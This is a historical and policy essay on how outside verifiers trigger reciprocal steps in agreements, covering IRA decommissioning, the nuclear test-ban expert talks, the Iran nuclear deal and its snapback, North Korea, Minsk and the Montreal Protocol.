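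The commissioners could also say more about why they believed the IRA. In CAIN's *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005), de Chastelain explains that he and Nieminen had handled every weapon. The totals were consistent with the British and Irish security forces' estimated range. Much of the ammunition was loose and of many sizes, which suggested that the IRA had gathered it from scattered hiding places. He had also heard that IRA members were searching the country for weapons.

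De Chastelain admitted that none of this could prove the IRA had kept nothing back. He still refused to give numbers or describe the method, and there were no photographs. In an account for The Open University, the journalist Brian Rowan writes that republicans had also been nervous about the announcement, because they had set up the initiative but could not control how de Chastelain and the clergymen would perform.

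The new UUP leader, Reg Empey, acknowledged that something significant had apparently happened. But Empey (2005), in *Statement by Reg Empey on the Decommissioning of Weapons by the IRA*, regretted that it had again "failed to maximise public confidence". Even after the final certificate, the next political step was delayed, and the DUP did not enter government with Sinn Féin until May 2007.

Within months, security sources in Northern Ireland told the commission that some IRA members had kept handguns and other arms, though without their leaders' approval. The Irish police had no such intelligence. The IICD's *Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, published in January 2006, describes how the IRA's representative had the group's leaders question each commander again. The commission upheld its finding because it had no evidence to the contrary. That was a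 reasonable standard for a secret arsenal, though it depended partly on the IRA's own word.

De Chastelain had said in 2005 that the governments would receive an inventory once every group had finished disarming. The delay was partly meant to keep republicans and loyalists from comparing their progress, because neither wanted to be seen disarming faster. But the commission closed in 2011 without giving the governments an inventory. It feared that publishing details would encourage attacks on groups that had disarmed and deter others from following, according to Paterson's *Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*. The US State Department holds the records. Both governments can have them released whenever they choose, according to MerrionStreet's *Minister Shatter publishes the Final Report of Independent International Commission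 on Decommissioning*.

### What persuaded the IRA?

The commission's presence does not explain the timing of the first act of disarmament, because the commission had been ready to verify one for four years. Leahy attributes most of the delay to the British government and the unionists, who were slow to carry out their side of the Agreement. Republican leaders had asked for much the same things since 1994: talks, prisoner releases, police reform and a timetable for the army's withdrawal. By this account, the Weston Park talks broke the deadlock because the British government finally made specific promises about the army.

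The dates give Leahy's argument some support, since the IRA agreed to a method within a week of the Weston Park package. But it had been discussing one with the commission since March, so the package can hardly have started the process. The British promises were also conditional and had no end date. Leahy relies partly on interviews with former republican prisoners and activists, who are likely to remember British delay better than their own. A former British civil servant told Leahy that republicans were "very keen to ask for things, but not so keen to do things". Even Good, the Methodist witness, thought republicans had at first expected to gain by delaying.

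Other historians, including Ed Moloney, argue that republicans kept their weapons to win more concessions until the attacks of 11 September forced them to start disarming. American opinion had turned sharply against armed groups, and the IRA was already in trouble over the arrest in August of three Irish republicans in Colombia. The IRA had agreed on a method before both events, so they did not start its move towards disarmament. But agreeing on a method is much easier than destroying a weapon, and the IRA had since withdrawn even that agreement. Jonathan Powell's view that the IRA would have disarmed anyway, but that the attacks sped up the process, seems about right.

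The IRA's own strategy had changed as well. Leahy argues in *Tactical use of armed struggle* that republican leaders always saw the IRA as a means of getting their opponents to negotiate. If so, its weapons lost much of their purpose once Sinn Féin was in government. In June 2001 Sinn Féin became the largest nationalist party, and Hauswedell and Brown think the time had come for it to get rid of the weapons, which were now a burden. Sinn Féin's leaders still had to move slowly enough to avoid a split. When the Real IRA broke away in 1997, Mo Mowlam, then the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, became convinced that their fear of a split was more than a bargaining tactic.

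The final act of disarmament in 2005 is harder to explain, because the state papers for those years are not yet fully available. Pressure on republicans had grown. openDemocracy described the republican movement as in crisis early that year, when the IRA offered to kill the men responsible for a murder if the victim's family wanted it to.

Party politics and the IRA's own calculations therefore probably explain most of the timing, but the commission made disarmament possible in a form the IRA could accept. Laurence McKeown, a former republican prisoner, told Leahy that the international figures understood why republicans could not hand weapons to the British. Probably no one else could have certified the result, because the British army and police were parties to the conflict and unionists would not have taken the IRA's word.

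But the commission covered only one side of the exchange. Leahy argues that London should have let international observers draw up a timetable for the army's withdrawal alongside disarmament. In 1924 the Reparation Commission had judged both whether Germany had taken its steps and whether France and Belgium had taken theirs. A similar arrangement in Northern Ireland might have saved some time, though British commanders would have resisted it. In June 1998 General Rupert Smith told Irish officials who wanted the watchtowers removed, "you'll not get me off those hills". An IRA bomb had injured him in South Armagh twenty years earlier.

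## What could scientists settle in the nuclear talks, and what could they not?

The commissioners who verified the IRA's disarmament came from outside the conflict. In the nuclear talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, governments appointed their own scientists, so the committees were not neutral in that sense. The scientists still agreed more easily than the diplomats. Their agreement did not help settle the dispute in 1946 over who should go first, but in 1958 it opened the way to formal negotiations and a pause in nuclear testing that lasted almost three years.

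### Controls first or prohibition first

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the eleven members of the Security Council and Canada. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. Once the authority was working, the United States would stop making bombs and destroy those it had. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

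Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. A system for checking compliance would follow.

Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, explains why neither side could easily accept the other's order. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after the war, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies, so the bomb had become the main source of American military power. The Soviets would have had to admit foreign inspectors and give up their own weapons project in return for an American promise to destroy its bombs once there were effective safeguards, with no date or stage specified.

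The two governments' dispute over the order of steps was largely about power, so taking every step at once would not have satisfied both. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, warned that if controls took effect in a single step and the United States gave up its monopoly, the Soviet Union would have the stronger military. The Soviets would presumably have objected too, because they would have lost the chance to build a bomb while the Americans still knew how to make one.

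### What the scientists of 1946 agreed on

By the end of July the talks were stuck, and the delegates asked a Scientific and Technical Committee whether effective control was possible. The committee's members, one scientific adviser from each of the twelve countries, met informally almost every day, finished a report by the end of August and adopted it unanimously in September. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) reproduces their conclusion that nothing in the available facts suggested that effective control was "not technologically feasible". They took no position on whether control was politically feasible, and did not recommend a particular system.

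The Soviet member voted for the report but noted that most of its conclusions were "hypothetical and conditional", because the committee had so little information. This was a fair description, since the United States kept much of what it knew secret and published estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 2 to 100 kilograms. The committee could therefore say only that a thousand tons of natural uranium a year would be enough for between 70 and 3,500 bombs.

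The scientists were more useful in identifying where the danger lay. Mines handle so much ore that inspectors could follow it fairly easily, but a plant that makes concentrated nuclear fuel produces small quantities that can go almost straight into a weapon. When delegates and experts worked out safeguards that autumn, they found that a well-run refinery could account for its uranium to within about 1% over a year. They could not rely on such accounting at plants that separated uranium isotopes, so they concluded that an international agency would have to manage those plants itself.

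This shifted the problem from measurement to sovereignty. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said it would lead to interference in countries' internal affairs. The delegates' closer study of the technical facts had made it clearer how much the Soviet Union would have to give up.

At the end of December the Commission approved its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report recommended that a treaty set out a schedule of steps and that the Commission decide when each stage was complete and the next should begin. But the Commission decided by majority vote, and the vote on the report had just shown that most members did not side with the Soviet Union. In 1924 the Allies had reassured Germany about a similar commission by adding independent arbitrators. The 1946 plan instead removed the Soviet Union's main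 protection, its veto, from decisions about punishment.

In 1947 the delegates could not agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant, since the nuclear fuel inside would survive it. They admitted a stalemate in May 1948 and suspended the talks in November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. American estimates of how long the Soviets would need had ranged from five to twenty-five years.

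Wu argues that American policymakers relied too heavily on a technical plan and gave little thought to what the Soviets could accept. That seems fair, though it is hard to think of a plan Stalin would have accepted when his own bomb was only a few years away. Another study of the period, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, finds that technical experts can strengthen support for radical schemes of control, but secrecy and fears about security can undermine that support.

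### The Conference of Experts

By the mid-1950s radioactive fallout had made nuclear tests unpopular around the world. A test ban was a smaller exchange than the one Baruch had proposed, because neither side would have to give up a weapon it already had. But the argument about order was much the same. The Soviet Union wanted a ban before controls, and the United States wanted the controls first. In 1957 the Soviets unexpectedly agreed that control posts could come before a treaty. This made it much more important to know whether the posts would work, and scientists could help answer that question.

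President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of experts in April 1958. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first replied that a test ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but he agreed in May. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. A single Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada faced separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, calls it in effect "a USSR-West conference".

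*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the Americans thought the experts at the meeting would find out whether a treaty was feasible, while the Soviets thought a treaty was already on its way and the experts were a formality. The American delegation had about a dozen scientific advisers and three fairly junior diplomats as observers. The Soviet delegation included a very senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

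The experts had little trouble agreeing on how to detect tests in the air and the sea. A deep underground explosion is harder to detect because the rock traps the radioactive debris, leaving only seismic waves as evidence. The one accepted way to tell these waves from an earthquake's was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while in an earthquake it first moves down at some stations. The method needs a clear signal at several stations, and the experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier. Its force was 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tons of TNT.

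The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events as small as one kiloton. Sir William Penney, the head of the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He thought this network could identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The conference recommended a system based on Penney's proposal.

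The experts could use seismology to work out roughly how many posts they needed to catch an explosion of a given size, but not how small an explosion they needed to catch, so Penney's compromise was partly political. They also left open who would order inspections. The West wanted an inspection for every unidentified suspicious event, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

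The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed that negotiations on a treaty begin on 31 October. He promised that the United States would not test for a year from that date unless the Soviets did. Khrushchev accepted the date but disliked the time limit. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each rushed through a series of tests in the remaining two months, then stopped.

The experts deserve only part of the credit. Fear of fallout was already pushing governments towards a ban, and the moratorium was an easy step because the governments stopped testing in parallel and any of them could start again. But Eisenhower had wanted some assurance that a ban could be checked before he negotiated one, and the experts gave him that.

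### New data and muffled explosions

The agreement on detection lasted about four months. The United States carried out more underground tests in October 1958, and in January 1959 its chief negotiator told Tsarapkin that the proposed network would reliably identify only explosions above about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the network would be unable to tell 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year from five-kiloton explosions. The experts had estimated 20 to 100. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, described the new data as considerably more reliable than the data from the Rainier test, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

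Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then worked out that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. He thought this might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. An American panel thought a factor of ten was more likely. The Soviets were outraged, and asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to get around it. Anyone designing an inspection system has to ask how people might cheat, but a method that works in theory may be hard to use. The Americans later planned a cavity for a muffled explosion of just 100 tons, which they expected to cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it.

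Because the Conference of Experts had dissolved, no body accepted by both sides could revise its findings. The United States revised them on the basis of its own tests, and the Soviets refused to consider the data because the seismometers were not the type the conference had specified. British and American scientists agreed on a table of what the network could detect, as the U.S. State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* records. But when Soviet scientists joined them in a working group in late 1959, the meeting ended without a joint statement, and each delegation wrote up its own views.

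Part of the reason may be that the scientists' answers had come to matter more. In the summer of 1958 they committed nobody to anything, but by late 1959 they would affect how many foreign inspectors entered the Soviet Union.

In February 1960 the United States suggested exempting the underground tests that were hardest to detect. A treaty would ban underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which American experts thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons. The Soviets accepted the threshold but wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. Richards and Zavales point out that the threshold was much less even-handed than it looked. Later research found that a magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons in typical rock at the Nevada test site but only 2.5 kilotons at what became the main Soviet site. It would have restricted Soviet tests about four times as tightly as American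 ones, though apparently neither government knew this.

New data brought the two sides somewhat closer. By 1962 American scientists had found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above that magnitude, not 100. The United States lowered its demand from 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory to between eight and ten. Khrushchev offered two or three. The Soviets saw inspections as a cover for espionage, and many in the US Congress thought even Kennedy's terms were too weak, so the remaining gap had little to do with seismology. The Soviet Union had also ended the moratorium in September 1961 with a huge series of tests that it had evidently been preparing for some time.

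In July 1963 the negotiators settled for a partial ban that did not depend on inspections. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no verification provisions, because each country expected to detect violations with its own equipment. Underground tests stayed legal unless they spread radioactive debris across a border, and countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

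The pessimists of 1959 were badly wrong. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the real number was about zero. Richards and Zavales write that seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963 by the end of that decade, even though the Geneva network was never built. With the network, they would have done about ten times better.

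The original report was closer to the truth than the correction that undermined it, though nobody could have been sure of this in 1959. Seismology improved so quickly partly because the dispute brought it far more money. The mistaken correction probably mattered, because it gave opponents of a full ban a respectable argument and led the United States to ask for more inspections than it needed.

### Twenty years of rehearsal

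In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, on Sweden's initiative, to work out how countries could share seismic data. Governments again appointed the members. The experts were instructed to design a system and estimate what it could detect, but to let governments judge whether that was good enough for a test ban.

Unlike the experts of 1958, the group also had time to test its ideas. In its first large trial, in 1984, countries exchanged basic measurements of seismic signals. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged full recordings. The third began in 1995 with a prototype of the worldwide network, and was still running while diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. When a trial exposed a weakness, the scientists could correct the design before any government relied on it for its security. In 1959, one of the parties had reported weaknesses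 in the 1958 experts' design in the middle of the negotiations.

The treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Its seismic network has 50 primary stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that send data on request. The total of 170 is the upper end of the range that the Conference of Experts had proposed for stations on land. Richards and Zavales put the network's detection limit in Eurasia and North America at a magnitude of about 3.25. An unmuffled explosion of that magnitude has a yield well below one kiloton.

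The treaty is not in force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Some opponents doubted that the network could detect very small tests. They also feared that American weapons would become unreliable without testing, and better detection would not have eased that fear. India refused to sign because the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by a fixed date. Gromyko had made a similar complaint in 1946, when he wanted the United States to give up the bomb before other countries accepted controls.

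Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023 to match the United States, which has signed the treaty but not ratified it. By then the treaty's monitoring network had detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

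## What happens when an inspector's report triggers the other side's next step?

In Geneva, scientists advised on treaties that governments had yet to write. In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, by contrast, the governments negotiated the order of steps themselves, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspection agency, certified that Iran had taken the first of them. Most nuclear-related sanctions ended on the day of that certification. But in 2018 the United States left the deal while the agency was still reporting that Iran was complying.

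Two other agreements failed for different reasons. North Korea and the countries negotiating with it never agreed on who would assess its nuclear declaration. In eastern Ukraine, the parties chose a body to assess a planned election, but the election never took place.

### The order the negotiators agreed

Iran had been under UN sanctions since 2006 for enriching uranium, which can produce fuel for power stations or, at about 90% purity, material for bombs. Iran denied wanting a bomb. If it dismantled its equipment first, the sanctions might stay. If the other governments lifted the sanctions first, they would lose their main means of pressure and the equipment might keep running.

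Iran negotiated the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) with the E3/EU+3, a group made up of China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The main text sets five milestones, and *Annex V* lists who does what at each.

| Milestone | When it fell due | Iran's steps | The other side's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finalisation Day | End of negotiations, 14 July 2015 | Start arranging inspections with the IAEA | Submit a resolution to the UN Security Council |
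| Adoption Day | 90 days after the Council's endorsement | Prepare its nuclear measures | Pass the EU law and issue the US waivers that lift sanctions, to take effect on Implementation Day |
| Implementation Day | When the IAEA verified Iran's measures | Complete those measures | Lift most nuclear-related sanctions |
| Transition Day | Eight years after Adoption Day, or sooner if the IAEA found all Iran's nuclear material in peaceful use | Seek ratification of stricter inspection rules | Lift more EU sanctions; ask Congress to end US ones |
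| Termination Day | Ten years after Adoption Day | – | End the remaining UN restrictions and the last EU sanctions |

The Iran nuclear deal describes the exchange on Implementation Day as simultaneous. Physically, Iran went first, since inspectors could not verify that it had removed a centrifuge (the machine that enriches uranium) until it had done so. Iran was protected because the other side had already prepared the European law and the American waivers, which needed only a date to take effect.

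The Security Council similarly committed itself in advance. Under the resolution reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), the old UN sanctions would end as soon as the Council received the agency's report. The Council did not have to vote again, so no member could decide at the last moment that Iran had not done enough.

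Adoption Day fell on 18 October 2015 and Implementation Day on 16 January 2016, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. Iran took those 90 days to finish, and it had a strong reason to work quickly because the sanctions would end whenever it finished.

### A five-page checklist

The IAEA's report, *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), covers eleven groups of measures. Iran had removed the core vessel from an unfinished reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium, and had filled the vessel's openings with concrete. It had no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, and had moved the surplus into storage that the agency monitored. It had stopped enriching uranium at Fordow, an underground site. It held no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, at a purity of up to 3.67%. The director general later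 told the agency's board that Implementation Day had occurred on the same day as a result of the report.

Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini's *Implementation Day Report* called the inspectors' report on Iran "essentially an item-by-item checklist" with few details about how Iran had complied. In Northern Ireland, General de Chastelain had lost the unionists' confidence because his certificates were vague. The lack of detail mattered less in Iran's case because the negotiators had already decided what would follow from a positive report and had chosen items that inspectors could count, weigh or look at.

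The agency also wanted to answer a harder question, whether Iran had once done research on nuclear weapons. The deal required Iran to finish answering the agency's questions about this by 15 October 2015, and the director general to give a final assessment by 15 December. But the lifting of sanctions did not depend on what the assessment concluded. If it had, the inspectors would have been deciding whether the whole agreement went ahead, based on evidence that was in parts more than a decade old.

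### How sanctions could return

The IAEA had less power over the later milestones. It could bring Transition Day forward by finding that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, but it could not postpone the date by withholding that finding. This gave Iran some certainty, but it also gave the deal's opponents their best argument, that restrictions would expire even if doubts about Iran remained.

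Restoring the sanctions did not require a finding by the agency. A party with a complaint would first take it to a Joint Commission of all the parties, which had 15 days to resolve it. The foreign ministers could then take another 15 days. During the same period, either side could ask for the opinion of an Advisory Board with one member from each side and one independent member. The commission had five days to consider this opinion, which was not binding.

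If the complaining government was still dissatisfied and thought the breach significant, it could notify the Security Council. The Council would then have 30 days to vote on a resolution to *keep* the sanctions lifted, and if it failed to pass one, they would return. Without extensions, the whole process would take up to 65 days. Because a veto would restore the sanctions rather than block them, the United States, Britain or France could bring them back alone, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

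Lifting the UN sanctions required an expert finding, but a single government could have them restored if it believed Iran was in serious breach. In 1924, by contrast, the Allies had let independent arbitrators make the final decision on whether Germany was in serious default. The 2015 negotiators seem to have worried more about someone blocking a justified penalty than about someone imposing an unjustified one.

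Iran had no comparable remedy. It could complain to the same commission, but if the United States broke its promises, Iran could only respond by ceasing to keep its own. It said in advance that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds for doing so. While the agency checked Iran's steps, nobody certified that the promised sanctions relief had reached Iran.

### The United States leaves

In its reports up to May 2018, the agency found that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, although Iran's stock of heavy water had twice gone slightly over the limit in 2016. President Trump withdrew from the deal anyway. The previous October he had declined to certify to Congress that the sanctions relief was proportionate to what Iran had given up, which inspectors cannot judge. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups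 abroad.

None of this was on the checklist. Trump wanted a different bargain, so a more thorough report would not have kept him in the deal. The United States also lost little by leaving. It had not put down the kind of deposit that Schelling recommends, and the president could restore American sanctions on his own authority. The sanctions that Washington had lifted were those on non-American companies, many of which stopped trading with Iran once the sanctions returned. European governments stayed in the deal but could not make their companies keep doing business with Iran.

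Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits one at a time. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. The agency recorded the breaches as carefully as it had recorded compliance, but its reports no longer obliged any other party to take its next step. When the United States tried to restore the UN sanctions in 2020, almost every other member of the Security Council replied that a country that had left the deal could not use its procedures.

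Trump's successor, Joe Biden, wanted to return to the deal, but this led to a new deadlock over who should move first. In February 2021 Biden said he would not lift sanctions until Iran went back to its enrichment limits. Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, wanted the United States to lift them all first and Iran to verify that it had. A judge of sanctions relief accepted by both sides might have helped, though the two governments had other disagreements too. The Secretary-General reported in United Nations (2022) that talks had not brought either country back to full implementation. On Transition Day, in October 2023, the EU kept the sanctions it had promised to lift, citing Iran's breaches.

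The power to restore UN sanctions on Iran was due to expire in October 2025. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* reports that Britain, France and Germany used it on 28 August, calling Iran's violations "clear and deliberate". They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. The association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that the Europeans thought Iran had not engaged seriously with the offer, while Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran had made good proposals of its own.

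On 19 September the Council voted nine to four, with two abstentions, against keeping the sanctions lifted (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*). The sanctions returned eight days later. The procedure restored the sanctions as its designers had intended, but it did not bring Iran back into compliance. The expiry date may have made this worse by forcing the Europeans to either use their last means of pressure or lose it. Iran, Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force.

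### Inspectors after the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-government board found that Iran was not complying with its obligations, because it had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since.

A second war began on 28 February 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* points out that military action has twice followed findings by the agency, and that Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover. The board's vote is very unlikely to have caused the first attack, because an air campaign takes more than a day to plan. But Iran would understandably now expect a report to bring it harm, whereas in 2016 one had brought it sanctions relief. The United States made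 the agency's position harder by offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran said this could tempt inspectors to spy for Washington.

In June 2026 the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. Axios' *READ* (2026) reports that Iran would first reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil, while the United States would lift its naval blockade and let Iran sell oil during 60 days of nuclear talks. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium under the agency's supervision, but the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) explains that the memorandum left enrichment itself to a final deal. The ceasefire broke down after two weeks, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. The 60 days ended on 17 August without an agreement.

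In September the IAEA board voted 23 to three to report Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such report in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Before the 2025 strikes, the agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency can no longer say where all of it is.

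The United States and Iran are again arguing about who should go first. In May the United States wanted nuclear concessions at once, while Iran wanted a permanent truce before discussing them, according to the Latin Times' *US-Iran Talks Stall After Tehran Refuses Up-Front Nuclear Concessions*. In November Iran proposed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz on the sixth day after Washington met its demands, including an end to sanctions and compensation for the war, and to start talks the next day. The Hindustan Times' *Iran sets 7 conditions for reopening Strait of Hormuz* reports that Trump had not accepted this. On 5 December Araghchi said talks were still possible if the Americans were serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

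The United States and Iran also disagree over how long Iran should stop enriching uranium. In April, Iranian sources quoted in Newsmax's *US, Iran Eye Interim Deal as Nuclear Talks Stall* (2026) said Washington wanted 20 years and Iran would accept three to five.

The return of the inspectors who would judge Iran's compliance has itself become one of the steps in dispute. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has suggested that Iran let them back in gradually. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports Iran's reply that normal inspections cannot resume under the threat of attack.

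### North Korea and "action for action"

In the Six-Party Talks, which began in 2003, the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea tried to persuade North Korea to give up its nuclear programme. North Korea promised to do so in a joint statement in September 2005, in which the parties agreed to proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action". They did not agree on who would decide whether a party had completed its step. The other parties also agreed to discuss giving North Korea a civilian reactor "at an appropriate time". The next day North Korea announced that it wanted the reactor before it dismantled anything.

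The principle worked fairly well while the steps were easy to see. In February 2007, North Korea agreed to shut down its reactor at Yongbyon within 60 days in return for fuel oil. It missed the deadline because it was waiting for $25 million frozen in a bank in Macau, but it shut down the reactor in July, and IAEA inspectors confirmed this. American experts then watched as North Korea disabled parts of the site. In June 2008, it blew up the reactor's cooling tower on television.

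That same week North Korea handed over a declaration of its nuclear activities, which was much harder to check. To check whether it had declared all its plutonium, inspectors would have needed to take samples at Yongbyon and probably visit other sites. In July the six governments agreed that their own experts would verify the declaration through visits, documents and interviews, with the IAEA advising and assisting. The experts could use other methods only if all six governments agreed, so North Korea could veto sampling that might have revealed undeclared plutonium.

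The United States had promised to remove North Korea from its list of states that sponsor terrorism, but would not do so until the two countries agreed on how to verify North Korea's declaration. North Korea said this had never been a condition, and stopped disabling Yongbyon. In October the United States took it off the list, relying on what American officials described as an oral understanding that included sampling. In November North Korea denied having agreed to any sampling. The talks broke down over verification in December, and North Korea left them for good in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned its rocket launch.

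If North Korea never intended to give up its weapons, no judge could have saved the agreement, but a judge with agreed methods would probably have revealed this before the United States made its concession. The IAEA was available in both the North Korean and Iranian cases, and it had already certified the shutdown of North Korea's reactor. Before any party's step fell due, the negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal had settled what inspectors would examine. The six governments in the North Korean talks left the most important part of that question until after North Korea had submitted its declaration, when any answer would hurt one of them.

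### An election that never took place

The Minsk agreement of February 2015 had a respectable body available to judge compliance. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include both Russia and Ukraine, was already monitoring the ceasefire and had long experience of observing elections. The order of the steps was still a problem, because the text put local elections in the occupied areas before Ukraine regained control of the border, and Ukraine argued that it could not hold a free election in territory that Russian-backed forces controlled.

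Frank-Walter Steinmeier, then Germany's foreign minister, proposed a compromise on the related question of when those areas would receive their special autonomous status. Under the "Steinmeier formula", a law granting that status would take effect provisionally on the evening of the election and become permanent if the OSCE reported that the vote had been free and fair. This looks a lot like Implementation Day, with an outside report as the trigger and the legal consequence drafted in advance.

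Ukraine accepted the formula in writing in October 2019. Thousands of people protested in Kyiv against what they called capitulation, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said there would be no election until foreign troops had left and Ukraine controlled the border. Neither condition was met, so the OSCE never had an election to judge. In February 2022, Russia recognised the two regions as independent states and invaded the rest of Ukraine.

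The formula linked autonomy to the election but did not settle whether the border or the election came first. Iran could reach its trigger alone, since it needed nobody's permission to remove its centrifuges. But an election in the Donbas required Ukraine to call it and Russia to let it be free, so either government could keep the OSCE's report from ever coming due. More observers or stricter standards would not have changed that. A different trigger, such as an OSCE finding that foreign troops had left, would at least have addressed Ukraine's objection. But Russia denied having troops there, and if Allan is right that the two governments wanted incompatible outcomes, Russia would have had little reason to let anyone make such a finding.

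## Can a standing panel keep revising the timetable?

The Dawes Committee and the Geneva Conference of Experts both disbanded after they reported, so neither could correct its work when new evidence arrived. The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to control chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, set up expert panels in 1989 and have kept them since. Under the original treaty, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, foam and solvents, starting in mid-1998. In November 1992 they agreed to stop using CFCs by 1996.

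Governments set these dates, while the panels only reported on how badly the ozone layer was damaged and what could replace the chemicals.

### Money first or commitments first

Industrial countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer, but they could not repair it alone. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) cites an estimate that China and India would account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008. Industrial countries wanted them to commit to limits before their industries grew, but developing countries wanted money and replacement technology before they accepted binding cuts.

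The 1987 treaty gave developing countries extra time and a general promise of help, but by 1989 Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users among them that had joined. That May, Mostafa Tolba, head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), proposed an international fund. Britain, the United States and other countries rejected it, preferring existing aid arrangements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *International Climate Fund to Save Ozone Gets Lukewarm Reception*.

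Nobody knew how much the fund would need. Consultants put India's extra costs up to 2010 at $1.2 billion, or $120 million if India kept using CFCs to recharge equipment. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Second Meeting* (1990) records that negotiators thought it too early to agree on a total for all developing countries, but decided to design the fund. They could proceed without a total because the first round of payments would cover only three years.

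At a London meeting in June 1990, the talks nearly collapsed over technology. Chemical companies had spent millions of dollars on patented substitutes and did not want to equip future competitors, while developing countries did not want to buy from those companies forever. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Accord Spurs Drive on Global Heating* (1990) reports that negotiators settled on "somewhat vague language", which postponed the substantive dispute over patents more than it resolved it.

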